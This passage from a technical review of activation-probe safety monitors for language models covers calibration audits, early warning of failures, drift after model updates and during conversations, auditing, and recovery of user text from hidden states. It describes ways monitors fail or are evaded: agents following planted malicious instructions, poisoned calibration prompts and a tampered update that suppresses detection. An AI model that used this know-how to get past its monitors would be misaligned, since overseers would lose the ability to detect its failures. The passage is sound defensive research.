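| Whether an agent will follow a malicious instruction planted in its data | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the monitors met the 80% requirement. In the first two settings, adding hidden states to the text features still raised the share caught at the 5% limit, by 26 and 11 percentage points respectively.

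In the third setting, hidden states added nothing. A separate probe, which averaged hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once. A probe on hidden states alone also exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms, flagging 14 of 75 cases with harmless attempts (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging at least 14 would have been about 0.2%, so the calibration tasks probably did not represent the test tasks.

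The browser setting had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so Gao's rule set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Its false alarm rate was therefore 0%, which would be misleading if reported alone.

AUROC can also be a poor guide for choosing between probes. In the refusal setting, Gao trained another probe to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC was lower than the first probe's (0.918 versus 0.934), but at the 10% limit it caught more refusals (81.1% versus 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar probe for the 5% limit did worse.

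The audit is good evidence that a high AUROC does not make an alarm valid, but much weaker evidence that activation monitors fail for agents in general. Both agent settings used hidden states from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the planted instructions came from one kind of attack. Each case in the third setting also combined ten attempts, which is a harder standard than judging a single run.

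Gao didn't test what happens after an alarm. The paper cites research in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful once its warnings triggered interventions. An operator therefore has to test the interventions as well as the monitor.

### Warning before the harm begins

An alarm that comes after the model has written a harmful passage may be accurate, but it is too late to prevent it. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measure when alarms come relative to the onset, the token at which a failure begins. They set a threshold so that at most 5% of healthy replies in the validation data cause an alarm, then check whether the first alarm in each failing reply comes before the onset.

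The test case is repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop until it reaches its length limit. Because every looping reply reaches that limit, a trivial rule that flags any reply when it does so had an AUROC of about 0.999, but this rule could never warn of a loop in advance. The table compares linear probes on three models.

| Linear probes tested by De Negri and colleagues | AUROC | First alarm before the onset | Median time of first alarm |
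|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The choice of layer also mattered more than the AUROC scores indicated. On Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop began as the worst layer did. On prompts from new sources, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, although the probes still detected almost every loop.

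The amount of warning a monitor must give depends on how long it takes to respond to an alarm. If a text classifier takes one second to check an alarm and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a warning 172 tokens ahead leaves time to act, but one 20 tokens ahead is too late unless the operator holds text back.

De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. To apply their test to such content, people would have to agree on where the harm begins. This is feasible for dangerous instructions but difficult for bad advice that is harmful only as a whole.

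### When the model is updated

A probe is fitted to one version of a model, but operators keep changing their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal on two open models, then changed the models in twelve ways without updating the probes.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of the combinations tested, depending on the method. Fine-tuning caused a fall of that size in 43% to 54% of combinations and left about 14% of probes with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for refusal the least.

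New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there but along different directions. This allows a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts the new hidden states into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·(Ah) + b)

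This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. Duan's standard was lenient, though, since recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough.

AUROC also doesn't detect a rise in false alarms at a fixed threshold, which matters more to an operator. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but the threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

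Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a change of this size in real models. They tested probes across 16 updates to public models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of these cases, and no probe counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

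Duan's repair does not reliably solve this problem. With one way of fitting the matrix, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case that Shire and Kim tried. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold worked much better. In the nine cases from the first part of their study, this brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

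The stored prompts then need protection. When attackers corrupted 1% of a set of 1,000, the new threshold let through at least 98% of harmful prompts. In another test, an attacker who controlled the update itself greatly reduced detection of one category of harm in three of five runs, without setting off either of two checks that need no new labels. Testing with labelled harmful prompts from every category revealed the loss each time. After an update, an operator should therefore reset the threshold and re-measure detection separately for each category of harm.

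A probe could also read something that changes less between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, run several hundred reference texts, called anchors, through each model. They describe a new hidden state h by its angle to the hidden state a(i) of each anchor:

r(i) = arccos[h·a(i) / (|h| |a(i)|)]

The list has one number per anchor whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another without new labels. In the main version, h and a(i) are each a concatenation of the hidden states from all layers. On two safety datasets, probes moved to a different model had AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on that model. They also held up better than ordinary probes when a model was updated. But the transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe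 trained on the target model worked well, so each model still needs to be tested.

### How to test for drift within a conversation

A conversation can change the scores even when the model has not been updated. The control questions suggested earlier can reveal this if they have known labels and appear at several points in the conversation.

A tester could copy many long conversations after, say, 1, 10 and 40 turns, and add a control to each copy, such as a plainly harmful request or a harmless one on the same topic. Some controls should depend on the earlier text, so that the same sentence is harmful after one conversation and harmless after another. The tester knows the right label for each version because they wrote both. Working in copies keeps the control from changing the role the model plays in the real conversation.

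At each point, the tester measures how many of the harmful controls and how many of the harmless ones the monitor flags at the threshold in use. The tester also checks calibration. About 80% of controls with a score near 0.8 should be harmful, if the mix of controls matches the one used to calibrate the monitor. Running the same controls in an empty context shows how much of any error comes from the conversation.

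Suppose the monitor flags 95% of harmful controls and 1% of harmless ones after the first turn. The results after 40 turns could point to different repairs:

- If it flags nearly 100% and 15%, all the scores have probably shifted upward, and a higher threshold for long conversations may be enough.
- If it flags 60% and 1%, the harmful scores have moved closer to the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would recover detection only by adding false alarms, so the monitor probably needs a new probe.
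- If the harmless controls score higher than the harmful ones, the direction has reversed, and no threshold will help.

The controls have to concern the topic under discussion, and testers should run them separately on each model. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed less confidence over several turns, while GPT-5.2 expressed more on open-ended topics. The study measured stated confidence rather than probe scores, but it suggests that a correction fitted to one model may be wrong for another.

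These tests need many harmless controls when the false alarm rate is low. By Gao's formula, confirming a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000 independent controls at every point in the conversation. Shire and Kim used a check that needs fewer, because it estimates the false alarm rate from the average and spread of the harmless scores. After model updates, it flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. The same check might detect changes between turn 1 and turn 40, but they tested it only on updates.

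An operator who repeats the test every day has a further problem. A daily test with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting drift would do so at least once in 100 days with a probability of 99.4%, if the days were independent. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a way to check continually without this problem. The method keeps a running measure of evidence M, which starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise while the calibration holds. Under that condition,

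P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm about drift to 5%, the operator waits until M reaches 20, so real drift may take longer to confirm.

### Who can run and check such a monitor?

Only someone with access to the hidden states can run the monitor. For a closed model, this means the developer or a host that runs the model for it. Google can use Kramár and colleagues' probes in Gemini, but a company that buys text-only access to Gemini cannot add its own. Anyone who hosts an open model can add probes to it, and *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) extends one probe design to 29 open-source base models.

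A developer could show some of this information to users. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested a chat interface that displays changes in a model's internal traits, such as empathy. But users can ignore the display. One participant rated the model as maximally empathetic after the interface had flagged a sharp shift away from empathy.

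Outside auditors can check some claims without access to the model. Gao's audit includes a replay that recalculates the reported results from stored scores, case identities and thresholds. With those records, an auditor could confirm the error rates, look for cases that appear in both training and test data, and check that the developer did not move the threshold afterwards, but could not confirm that the scores came from the deployed model.

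A stronger audit would let the auditor write new controls, including long conversations, and receive the monitor's score for each. The developer should not see these controls in advance. The scores would also help an attacker, so the developer would have to limit who receives them. The auditor would need to inspect the running system, or watch the developer send the controls through it, to confirm that the tested monitor is the one in use.

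### The privacy cost of storing activations

Hidden states can reveal everything a user wrote. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. The proof does not cover models whose numbers are deliberately rounded. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models.

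They also recovered the exact text from the hidden states at one layer. Their method tries possible first tokens until one produces the stored hidden state, then keeps that token and searches for the next one until it has the whole prompt. The method requires the model's weights and a hidden state for every token. Recovering the text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient way of doing so to future work.

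An operator should protect activations as carefully as the conversations themselves, whether it stores them or sends them to an auditor or another company's monitoring service. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) warns against treating hidden states as a privacy boundary, which organisations often do because they assume nobody can turn them back into words.

Most monitoring doesn't require storing hidden states. For a 1,000-token prompt, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 260 megabytes at two bytes per number, whereas one score per token takes a few kilobytes. The operator can calculate the scores while the model runs and then discard the hidden states. Old hidden states would not show how an updated model behaves, so the operator needs prompts to run again, which can come from volunteers or invented conversations. The scores still need protection, because a record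 that a monitor flagged someone for seeking help with a weapon could do serious harm, and most such records would be false alarms.
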